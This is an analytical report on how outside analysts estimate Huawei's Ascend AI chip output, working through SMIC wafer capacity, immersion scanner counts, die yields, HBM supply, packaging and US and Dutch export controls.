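# Estimating China's AI Chip Output from Lithography, Memory and Packaging

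## What is counted and why output has to be inferred

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI processors, the chips used to train and run AI models. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 and is now China's leading designer of such chips. It relies mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). Neither company publishes how many Ascend chips it makes, so outside analysts estimate the number from the manufacturing tools, silicon wafers, memory and assembly needed to produce them. Their published figures for 2025 ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 finished chips.

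Some of the trouble comes from the word "chip". The research institute Epoch AI points out in its study of Huawei's production that people use it for both a single piece of silicon and the complete packaged device. A die is one piece of processed silicon. A unit, or finished chip, is one complete package of processor dies and memory, ready to mount in a server. Huawei's main product of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processor dies, so a million dies make at most half a million units.

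### How an AI chip is made

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across. A lithography machine, or scanner, projects the pattern of one circuit layer onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch that pattern into the surface, deposit new material and inspect the result. The factory repeats this cycle many times until the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits, then cuts the wafer into individual dies.

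Some of the dies do not work, because a single defect in the wrong place can ruin a circuit. The share that work is the die yield. Yield is lower for large dies, since each covers more of the wafer and is more likely to contain a defect, and AI processor dies are very large. Those in recent Ascend chips measure about 400 to 665 mm², while the Kirin 9020, a Huawei smartphone processor, measures 137 mm², according to Epoch AI. The practical limit for a single die is roughly 850 mm².

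A processor die is of little use unless memory can supply it with data fast enough. AI chips mostly rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A memory company makes dies of ordinary working memory (DRAM) on separate wafers and stacks them, typically eight or twelve high, to form HBM. The stack has to sit right beside the processor because thousands of very fine wires connect the two, far more than a circuit board could carry. Those wires run through an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper routing and no computing circuits.

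Packaging joins processor dies, memory stacks and an interposer into one device. This step has its own yield, and failures are expensive because a failed package can ruin the attached die and memory, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its dataset on chip components. A bad 910C package can waste two good dies and all the memory around them.

### Who does what, and why they do not say how much

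Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC makes processor dies for them on its 7 nm-class process, its most advanced process family. The number labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, and the smaller XMC are beginning to produce HBM. China's packaging industry is older and has established firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

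Huawei can restrict how much SMIC capacity its Chinese competitors receive, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that draws heavily on anonymous industry and government sources. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes Huawei building its own factories and aiming to bring processor dies, memory and packaging under its own control. If those factories start making Ascend dies in volume, an estimate that looks only at SMIC will miss that output.

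TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most of the world's advanced processors, reports its wafer revenue for each process generation, so analysts can estimate how many wafers it makes. In the fourth quarter of 2025, its revenue from 3 nm wafers was $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides that by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers, which is within 4% of a separate estimate from SemiAnalysis. Analysts can't do the same for SMIC's 7 nm-class lines because SMIC doesn't publish wafer revenue for them.

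The most likely reason for the companies' silence about output is legal exposure, though this is an inference from their circumstances. CSIS regards SMIC's 7 nm production on American equipment as already illegal under US rules. Its sources also say that SMIC obtained machines from Chinese firms that had promised their US suppliers to make only older types of chips, and that Huawei ordered dies from TSMC through shell companies. A precise production figure would show American officials how well their restrictions were working, and perhaps give them a reason to tighten those restrictions.

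Huawei does publish specifications, release plans and an occasional count of large systems. In his keynote speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), the Huawei executive Eric Xu said that more than 300 Atlas 900 A3 systems had been deployed, each holding "up to" 384 Ascend 910Cs. A year later Huawei put the figure for 910C systems above 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). These counts do not give the actual number of chips in each system, and they leave out chips that Huawei sells in other forms.

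Analysts watch tools, memory and foreign fabrication because export controls limit China's access to all three. In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, which had made the original Ascend 910, and in January 2025 it adopted a rule that reserves advanced foundry production for approved customers. That leaves Chinese designers dependent on SMIC, which has never been able to import extreme-ultraviolet scanners, the most advanced lithography machines. Since 2022 Washington has also restricted American machines for etching, deposition and inspection, and in December 2024 it extended the controls to advanced HBM. A Chinese company short of memory or factory tools therefore has to rely on stocks, domestic suppliers or smuggling instead of ordering more from abroad. An analyst who can estimate those sources can use them to estimate output.

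### What the Ascend chips contain

Four products account for nearly all the production that analysts try to count in 2025 and 2026.

| Chip | Processor dies | Memory | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1, about 665 mm² | 64 GB of HBM in 4 stacks | On sale by 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | 2, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of HBM in 8 stacks | Launched in the Atlas 900 A3 system, March 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB of Huawei's HiBL 1.0, possibly not true HBM | First quarter of 2026 |
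| Ascend 950DT | 2, about 400 mm² each | 144 GB or 96 GB of Huawei's HiZQ 2.0 HBM in 4 stacks | Planned for the fourth quarter of 2026; in use by September |

The 910C counts as two 910Bs in one package. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports four HBM stacks per 910B, and Epoch AI's figures of 128 GB per 910C and 16 GB per stack imply eight per 910C. Patel and colleagues treat 13 million stacks as enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which also works out to about eight each.

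Less is certain about the 950 generation. Both versions use the same processor silicon. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* lists two more dies in each package, for input and output, that production estimates normally omit. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory, partly because a purported image of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. If so, Huawei can build the 950PR without using its scarce HBM.

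The 950DT also has two reported memory capacities. Xu announced it with 144 GB, but a Huawei product page lists a server with eight 950DTs and 768 GB in total, or 96 GB each. Epoch AI attributes the difference to a smaller version with four stacks of eight memory dies instead of four stacks of twelve. Defective parts do not explain the figure, because a 144 GB chip with one dead stack would still have 108 GB. The smaller version needs the same number of stacks per unit but a third fewer memory dies.

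Release dates can also change. A cluster of 950DTs was running in Shanghai in September 2026, ahead of the announced quarter, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei has also moved up the next generation, the Ascend 960. Xu gave its date as the fourth quarter of 2027, but TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) puts the first version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of that year.

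### Capacity, dies, assembled units and shipments

Much of the confusion in public discussion comes from treating four different quantities as if they were all "production".

Capacity is the maximum number of wafers a factory can start each month. Ascend gets only part of SMIC's capacity, because SMIC uses the same lines for Huawei's smartphone processors and for other customers. CSIS calculates that if SMIC reached 50,000 wafers a month and used them all for Ascend, it would have enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month, or 4.8 million a year, before packaging losses. CSIS calls that allocation unlikely, so the result is an upper limit on output at that capacity, not a forecast.

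Dies produced is the number of working processor dies that come off those wafers. It can be much higher than the number of finished chips. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. But they put Huawei's shipments at 805,000 units, including those with dies from TSMC, because there was not enough memory for the rest. Huawei can turn the surplus dies into AI chips later if it finds the memory.

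Units assembled are packages that work after packaging and testing, while units shipped are those that have gone to a customer. The two counts can differ widely. Nvidia, the dominant American maker of AI chips, reportedly held about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Huawei's own cloud business runs services on Ascend systems, so an analyst also has to decide whether chips transferred within the company count as shipped. Published comparisons sometimes mix the two counts. Epoch AI, for example, compares the 800,000 units it estimates Huawei *produced* in 2025 with the 4.5 million that Nvidia *sold*.

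These quantities also differ in timing. Epoch AI assumes about five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend, so memory wafers started in the autumn go into the following year's chips. The lag matters most when capacity is growing fast. Epoch AI also treats each year's capacity figure as the level at the end of that year. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate of what Huawei could build in 2026 with only Chinese-made HBM by a factor of four.

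Counting chips made by Huawei is also different from counting chips made in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the 910B as a chip fabricated in mainland China. CSIS's sources later reported that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's shell companies, a stock that analysts call the die bank. The product name is therefore not enough to establish where a chip's silicon was made. A 910C with Taiwanese dies and Korean memory belongs in a count of Huawei's output, but it is not evidence of what Chinese factories can do once the foreign parts run out. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is about 1.5 million Ascend units, of which only around 240,000 contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use the 950PR's memory, which may well be Chinese. Conversely, SMIC makes AI processors for Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei, and those belong in a national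 total but not in Huawei's.

### The basic identity

Most estimates of finished chips, however elaborate, rest on one piece of arithmetic. Divide the good dies by the number each unit needs. Divide the memory stacks by the number each unit needs. The smaller result is the number of packages that Huawei can attempt, and the packaging yield is the share of those that work. In symbols:

*U* = *y* × min(*D* ÷ *d*, *M* ÷ *m*), with *U* no greater than *y* × *P*

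Here *U* is the number of finished units, *y* the packaging yield, *D* the supply of good processor dies, *d* the number of dies per unit, *M* the supply of memory stacks and *m* the number of stacks per unit. *P* is packaging capacity, the number of packages the assembly lines can start in the period. *D* and *M* include inventory from earlier periods as well as new production.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Huawei has 1,000,000 good dies and 3,200,000 memory stacks, that each package takes two dies and eight stacks, and that 80% of packages work. The dies are enough for 500,000 packages but the memory is enough for only 400,000, so Huawei starts 400,000 packages and gets 320,000 finished chips. It has 200,000 dies left over, and the 80,000 failed packages have used up 640,000 stacks.

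Doubling the supply of dies in this example would not raise output, because memory is the binding constraint, the input that limits the total. Another 400,000 stacks would allow 50,000 more packages and yield 40,000 more finished chips. If the assembly lines could start only 300,000 packages, output would fall to 240,000 finished chips, and both dies and memory would be left over. An estimate of Ascend output can therefore be badly wrong even when it rests on an accurate estimate of SMIC's wafer capacity.

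The identity applies to one product at a time. With the same dies and memory, and enough packaging capacity, Huawei could instead build a chip with one die and four stacks, like the 910B. The memory would be enough for 800,000 packages, of which 640,000 would work, twice as many as before. Each would have about half the computing power, so analysts compare totals across products by converting them into a common measure such as H100-equivalents. For a year like 2026, when Huawei is building the 910C and both versions of the 950, analysts also have to assume how Huawei divides its dies and memory among them.

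## From lithography tools to wafer capacity

The supply of good dies, *D* in the identity above, depends first on how many wafers SMIC can run on its 7 nm-class process, which analysts estimate from its machines. China imports almost all of its immersion DUV scanners, the lithography machines that print a chip's finest layers, and nearly all of those imports come from ASML of the Netherlands. An analyst who knows how many scanners a factory has and how many wafers each can process in a month can calculate an upper limit on the factory's capacity.

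### Counting the imported scanners

China's customs statistics give the value of imported machinery by type, country of origin and the importer's province. The province is a clue to the buyer. For instance, SMIC's first 7 nm-class lines are in Shanghai, while the memory maker CXMT has a large plant in Hefei, Anhui province. But a company can register an import in one province and install the machine in another, and the machinery categories are broad.

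In July 2023 China imported $626 million of Dutch lithography machines, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, the South China Morning Post reported. That total includes both immersion scanners and cheaper models. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a think-tank paper that argues for tighter controls, values about 90 immersion scanners at $5 billion to $7 billion, or $56 million to $78 million each. At those prices the July imports would cover eight to eleven immersion scanners at most. The customs data are better evidence of when China bought machines than of how many immersion scanners it bought. The surge came shortly before Dutch restrictions on the newest immersion models took effect, which looks like stockpiling.

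The US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from five companies that hold 80–85% of the world market for chipmaking tools: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American firms Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. According to the committee's report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the five companies sold $38 billion of tools and services to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner sales, by number of machines, rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. The committee wants stricter controls, but the figures come from the toolmakers.

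The American Enterprise Institute applies that 70% to the 129 immersion scanners ASML shipped worldwide in 2024, which gives the 90 or so machines it values. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, estimates that about 350 immersion scanners now operate in China but does not explain the estimate's source. The figure is at least consistent with the American Enterprise Institute's "several hundred", and would mean about a quarter of the fleet arrived in 2024. According to SemiWiki, ASML's China president said in 2023 that the company's installed base in China would be close to 1,400 by the end of the year, but that number included every kind of lithography machine plus measurement equipment.

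Sales figures don't show which production line a scanner ends up on. Most of the recent purchases were of the NXT:1980i, an older immersion model that ASML could still sell to many Chinese companies for making less advanced chips. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that Chinese firms stockpile these machines or divert them to advanced lines. If so, a buyer's stated purpose doesn't reliably indicate how a scanner will be used.

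### Why a 7 nm-class wafer needs so many exposures

The smallest feature a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography*, the numerical aperture measures how much light the lens collects, and *k*₁ depends on the manufacturing process but cannot physically go below 0.25. Immersion scanners use 193 nm light and have an aperture of 1.35, so their resolution limit is about 36 nm. A line that wide and an equal gap together take up a little over 70 nm, whereas the finest lines on a 7 nm-class chip repeat roughly every 30 to 40 nm.

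Multipatterning closes the gap in one of two ways. The factory can split a dense pattern across several masks, the plates that carry the circuit design, and expose and etch each in turn. Or it can print one coarse set of lines, deposit a thin film on their sides and etch the original lines away, which leaves two thin walls where each line stood. Doing this twice, which is called self-aligned quadruple patterning, gives four lines for each one the scanner printed. SMIC and TSMC both used this method to reach 7 nm. It saves scanner time but adds a great deal of deposition and etching, and the factory still needs further exposures to cut the lines into useful pieces.

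SMIC has not published how many immersion exposures it uses per wafer. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps on a 7 nm wafer, including two to four exposures for each of a dozen or so critical layers, but a factory can print many of the coarser layers on dry scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process needs about 19 multipatterning masks without extreme-ultraviolet light and about 10 with it. That count stops at the second layer of wiring, so the full number is higher. A reasonable range is 20 to 80 immersion exposures per wafer.

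### The scanner calculation

The conversion from scanners to wafers is then simple:

wafers per scanner per month = hourly throughput × hours × utilisation ÷ exposures per wafer

With illustrative inputs of 250 wafers an hour, 70% utilisation and 40 exposures per wafer, a scanner makes 127,750 exposures in a 730-hour month. That is enough for about 3,200 finished wafers, so a factory with a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month needs about 14 such scanners.

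ASML gives a record output of 4,600 wafers a day for its NXT:2000i, and this figure can replace the separate inputs for throughput and utilisation. The illustrative case's 70% utilisation is less cautious than it sounds, because it works out at 4,200 wafers a day, over 90% of the record. SMIC probably does worse on older machines, so the table adds two more pessimistic cases. Both assume 80 exposures per wafer, and the last also halves the daily output.

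| Assumptions | Wafers per scanner per month | Scanners for 20,000 wafers a month | For 45,000 | For 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,200 exposures a day, 40 per wafer | 3,194 | 6 | 14 | 25 |
| 4,600 exposures a day, 80 per wafer | 1,749 | 11 | 26 | 46 |
| 2,300 exposures a day, 80 per wafer | 874 | 23 | 51 | 91 |

Even in the harshest case, making 45,000 wafers a month would require about 15% of a fleet of 350 scanners. The scanners China bought in 2024 alone would be more than enough. The American Enterprise Institute reaches a similar result with more generous assumptions. It assumes that each machine runs nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, or 2.4 million exposures a year, and concludes that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7 nm-class wafers. At 80 exposures per wafer, its inputs give 2.7 million wafers a year, or about 225,000 a month, which is far more than anyone thinks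 China makes.

A count of scanners therefore gives only a loose upper limit on wafer capacity. It can show that China has enough lithography machines for its present output, but it can't distinguish 20,000 wafers a month from 80,000.

Much of the slack exists because most of the fleet is used for other products. Factories use immersion scanners for memory and for 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. CXMT has no extreme-ultraviolet machines either, so it also needs immersion multipatterning for its newer DRAM and competes for the same equipment. Beijing could move scanners from older products to AI chips, but the companies that own them would make fewer of those products.

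### Other tools, materials and servicing

The remaining slack may reflect shortages of other equipment. Self-aligned patterning needs many etching and deposition machines. American companies are strong in this field, and US controls on it are stricter than those of US allies. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies already under US restrictions, 56% less than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee. ASML alone sold such companies $2.98 billion. SMIC may therefore have had less trouble getting scanners than getting etching and deposition machines.

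The restrictions did not cut SMIC off. Between 2021 and 2024, US officials approved 149 of the 262 licences that two toolmakers requested for exports to SMIC and its affiliates. The approved licences were very likely for equipment meant for older processes. American firms also sold large amounts of equipment to newer Chinese companies before the US restricted them.

Domestic suppliers fill part of the gap. Their share of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts the domestic share above 40% in etching and deposition, at 25% in inspection and measurement, and at 18% in lithography. CSIS thinks the gains probably come from equipment for older processes, so they may do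 little for 7 nm-class lines.

A scanner also needs a coater track, a machine that spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, on each wafer and develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 89% of that market in 2022, and the leading Chinese supplier has only reached 28 nm-class work. China also imports photoresist, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the type that immersion scanners use.

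ASML's machines need specialised servicing about every six months, according to an expert cited in CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary that argues for ending this servicing in China. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects that the Chinese fleet would degrade significantly within a year without it. ASML still services machines in China, but its former chief executive Peter Wennink has said that it cannot use American spare parts that fall under export controls. Chinese factories also use independent engineers, who fit older ASML scanners with new wafer stages, sensors and optical parts bought through secondary channels, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Each of these problems lowers the utilisation term in the formula, but outsiders can't measure by how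 much.

### How much advanced capacity SMIC has

SMIC does report its total capacity, which sets some bounds. According to TrendForce, it reached 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026. A 12-inch (300 mm) wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this equals about 490,000 of the larger wafers. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the company added 50,000 12-inch wafers of monthly capacity in 2025 and planned to add about 40,000 more in 2026, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*. He also described capital spending as high. Neither the spending nor the added capacity is broken down by process, and most of both may have gone into older chips.

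The most widely used estimate of advanced capacity is by Patel and colleagues, who put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. The increase from 45,000 to 60,000 would take up three-eighths of SMIC's planned expansion for 2026, a large share but not an implausible one given the demand for AI chips.

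Other estimates are much lower. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* (2026) cites two people who put the whole country's output of relatively advanced chips below 20,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x* reports an estimate by the investment bank UBS of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese processes at 28 nm and below, and infers that 7 nm-class capacity must be considerably smaller. The UBS range is hard to reconcile with SMIC's own expansion unless most of the new lines make chips on processes older than 28 nm.

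| Source | What it covers | Wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC capacity, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia | National output of relatively advanced chips | Under 20,000 in 2026; target of 100,000 within one to two years |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | National capacity, 28 nm and below | 30,000 to 50,000 |

Part of the gap between Patel and colleagues' estimate and Nikkei Asia's may come from comparing capacity with output. A new line can have all its machines in place and still run few wafers while engineers work out its problems. SMIC as a whole was running at nearly 94% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). But advanced lines are probably only about a tenth of that capacity, so they could run at half capacity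 without lowering the average much. One of the estimates may also be wrong. Patel and colleagues made their forecast in September 2025 and did not publish the full calculation, while Nikkei Asia's estimate relies on unnamed sources.

Wafer numbers can also change for technical reasons. Nikkei Asia reports that Huawei's newest processors use N+3, an enhanced version of SMIC's 7 nm process with performance closer to 5 nm. Finer features generally require more exposures and etching, so the same tools would process fewer wafers.

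China's targets are far more ambitious. One of Nikkei Asia's sources said the country wants to add another 500,000 advanced wafers of capacity by 2030. That would take about 160 to 570 more scanners, under the assumptions in the scanner table. Lithography could then become the limit again, even for a country with 350 machines.

### Huawei's own factories

The main evidence on the factories Huawei is building itself is spending on tools. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei and its network of linked companies bought $7.3 billion of tools in 2024, up 27% from 2023. That would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment, though it bought almost none in 2022. The figure was first published in autumn 2024, so it was partly a forecast. It is also hard to reconcile with the same analysis's figure of "over $9B" for Huawei's total tool purchases, because growth of 27%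 implies about $5.7 billion in 2023, which would bring the total for the two years to $13 billion.

The House Select Committee's data support the general picture. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the committee links to Huawei, were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. The US did not restrict them until December 2024, after most of those purchases.

Estimating wafer capacity from spending is mostly guesswork. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* puts lithography at nearly a quarter of world spending on chipmaking equipment. If Huawei's network spent the same share of its $7.3 billion on lithography, and bought only immersion scanners, it would get roughly 23 to 33 of them. Those could support 20,000 to 105,000 wafers a month on a 7 nm-class process. The figure for AI processors is surely lower, since Huawei also wants to make its own memory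 and took some of the tools apart to copy them.

There is little evidence that Huawei's own factories are producing chips. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, although they also cited reporting that Huawei's factories could together overtake SMIC in 2026. Nikkei Asia describes one of these factories, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot lines. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, dates only from late 2023 and "aims" to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Until someone identifies a Huawei-made Ascend die on the market, it seems safer to treat these factories as potential capacity than to add them to the total.

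Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, is further along. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* reports that several thousand wafers a month are expected by the end of 2026. Huawei has given Hua Hong technical support, but the wafers will not necessarily become Ascend chips.

### Chinese-made immersion scanners

SMIC has been testing a domestic immersion scanner since September 2025. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up with links to Huawei, built the machine, which the *Financial Times* compared to an ASML model from 2008. SMIC aimed to bring it into production lines from 2027.

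On 27 July 2026, The Information published *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, and ASML lost about $44 billion in market value. "Mass production" meant around five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. ASML (2026) puts its own immersion capacity at about 130 machines for the year, with 30% more planned for 2027. On 28 July, Reuters named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in teams from leading Chinese lithography start-ups. Reuters' single source said the machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first units in 2026 for testing on production lines rather than for volume chipmaking. Many of the components come from Japan, and delays there limited the 2026 total to about five machines.

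The reports give no figure for throughput, which Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, argues matters more than how finely a machine can print. An immersion scanner has to move the wafer very fast under a thin layer of water. At high speed, bubbles form in the water and droplets stay on the wafer, which spoils the image and the alignment between exposures. The first wafers from ASML's own immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects each, and ASML needed years to solve the problem. Raaijmakers guesses that a Chinese machine now manages "only a handful of wafers per hour", compared with about 100 for a commercially useful system and more than 300 for ASML's best.

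The capacity estimate depends heavily on that guess. If all 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 arrive and run 70% of the time, with 40 exposures per 7 nm-class wafer, the scanner formula implies they could support 32,000 wafers a month at a speed of 100 wafers an hour, but only 1,600 at five an hour. The higher figure would be a large addition to SMIC's lines.

A new scanner has to be precise as well as fast. Multipatterning works only if successive exposures line up to within a few nanometres, and the scanner also has to match the ASML machines that print the other layers. Raaijmakers and @lithos_graphein both point out that Nikon, which makes capable immersion scanners, has struggled to win customers from ASML. Chinese factories have a stronger reason to persist with a new scanner than Nikon's potential customers did, because they may lose access to ASML altogether. Since the end of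 2025 they have also had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected in June 2026 a commercially viable domestic scanner for 7 nm to arrive between 2032 and 2038. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that Chinese lithography makers had not made significant progress, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet has an interest in reassuring investors, but no one has reported a production wafer from a Chinese immersion scanner, so these machines should add almost nothing to estimates for 2026 and probably little for 2027.

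### Controls on tools and ASML's sales to China

The controls on scanners came in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to buy ahead of each one. The Netherlands has blocked extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019. In late 2023 it restricted sales of the three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i, to all of China. For the older NXT:1980i, US rules required a licence only for sales to a small group of advanced factories, and Chinese orders for it nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. That model can also make 7 nm-class chips, though with lower efficiency and yield. In December 2024 the US also restricted software that adapts immersion scanners for multipatterning.

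China's share of ASML's system sales has since fallen from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. The company expects China to account for about 20% of its total sales in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But ASML's total sales have grown quickly. In July it forecast €43 billion to €45 billion for the year, and a fifth of that is about €9 billion, compared with nearly $12 billion from China in 2024. Assuming that half the share means half as many machines would therefore underestimate how much equipment is still arriving.

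The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would go much further. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to any customer in China, stop the servicing of scanners already there, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. By late November its supporters had attached it to the Senate's defence bill, according to @lithos_graphein. The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). The bill was still a proposal on 27 November, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026).

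A ban on sales alone would have little effect on Ascend output in the next year or two, because China already has several times as many scanners as its advanced lines need. The effect of a servicing ban is harder to judge. If CNAS is right about how quickly the machines degrade, output could start to fall within a year, although factories could keep the advanced lines running with parts from scanners on older lines. @lithos_graphein opposes the bill because, once ASML leaves, Chinese engineers would be free to take 350 scanners apart and collect the operating data that ASML now withholds, which could give domestic toolmakers the knowledge they lack.

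## From wafers to working processor dies

An analyst who has a figure for SMIC's wafer capacity still needs three more numbers to estimate the supply of good Ascend dies: the share of wafers that SMIC gives to Ascend, the number of dies that fit on a wafer, and the share of those dies that work. The calculation multiplies them:

*D* = *W* × *a* × *N* × *Y*

*D* is the supply of good dies, as in the identity for finished chips. *W* is the number of 7 nm-class wafers SMIC completes in the period, *a* the share of those wafers allocated to Ascend, *N* the number of dies per wafer and *Y* the die yield. Geometry gives *N* to within a few per cent. SMIC publishes neither *a* nor *Y*, and doubling either doubles the estimate of *D*.

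### Dies per wafer and die yield

For a 300 mm wafer and a die of area *A* in mm², the usual approximation is:

*N* = π × 150² ÷ *A* − π × 300 ÷ √(2*A*)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 665 mm² die gives 106 − 26 = 80. CSIS reached the same figure by counting how many rectangular dies fit on the circular wafer, and Morgan Stanley uses 78, as Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

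Yield depends on how many defects the process leaves behind. If defects fall at random with an average density of δ per cm², a die with an area of *A* cm² collects *A* × δ of them on average. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, gives the chance that it collects none:

*Y* = exp(−*A* × δ)

Doubling the die area squares the yield, because the area is in the exponent. A process that yields 50% on one die yields 25% on a die twice the size.

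SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, but the yield of a single chip is enough to calculate it. Epoch AI assumes that the 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor yields 70%, which implies −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm². The table applies that density to larger dies.

| Die | Area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies per wafer | Chips per wafer, before packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
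| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 459 | 70% | 321 | 321 |
| Ascend 950 processor die | 400 mm² | 143 | 35% | 50 | 25 |
| Ascend 910C processor die | 665 mm² | 80 | 18% | 14 | 7 |
| Hypothetical single large die | 800 mm² | 65 | 12% | 8 | 8 |

The 70% yield for the Kirin is an assumption, and the estimates for large dies are very sensitive to it. If the Kirin's yield were 50%, the defect density would be 0.51 defects per cm², and only about 3% of 665 mm² dies would work.

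### Why Huawei cut the size of its dies

In this example, one wafer supplies enough dies for seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Part of the gain comes from the 950 using 40% less processor silicon. The smaller die also doubles the yield, which Epoch AI thinks is probably why Huawei made the change. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, while Huawei has to get most of its 950 dies from SMIC's less mature process.

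Using two small dies instead of one large one also increases the number of working processors per wafer. A wafer would yield only eight good 800 mm² dies, each with the same area as the pair in a 950. The chance that two neighbouring 400 mm² dies both work is 35% squared, or 12%, the same as the yield of the large die. The gain comes from testing the small dies before assembly, so that Huawei can discard the bad ones and pair any two that work. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) likewise argues that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese designers reasonable yields and large volumes.

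A denser process may explain some of the reduction in size. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart the Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC makes on N+3, the successor to N+2. They found that the basic building blocks of its circuits are 9.5% smaller in each direction than on N+2, or about 18% smaller in area. At that density, a 665 mm² design would still cover about 545 mm². So even if the 950 uses N+3, Huawei must have removed circuits from the processor die or moved them elsewhere. The separate input and output dies reported in each 950 package could account for some of the difference.

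### Where the yield formula goes wrong

The formula fits at least one pair of TSMC chips. CSIS says about 41.5% of Nvidia's processors were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Nvidia's A100 die measured 826 mm², so the formula gives a defect density of about 0.11 per cm². At that density, it predicts a 92% yield for Apple's A12, a phone processor of about 83 mm², and CSIS gives the A12's yield as over 90%. On these figures, the SMIC process in the worked example leaves about two and a half times as many defects per cm² as TSMC's did.

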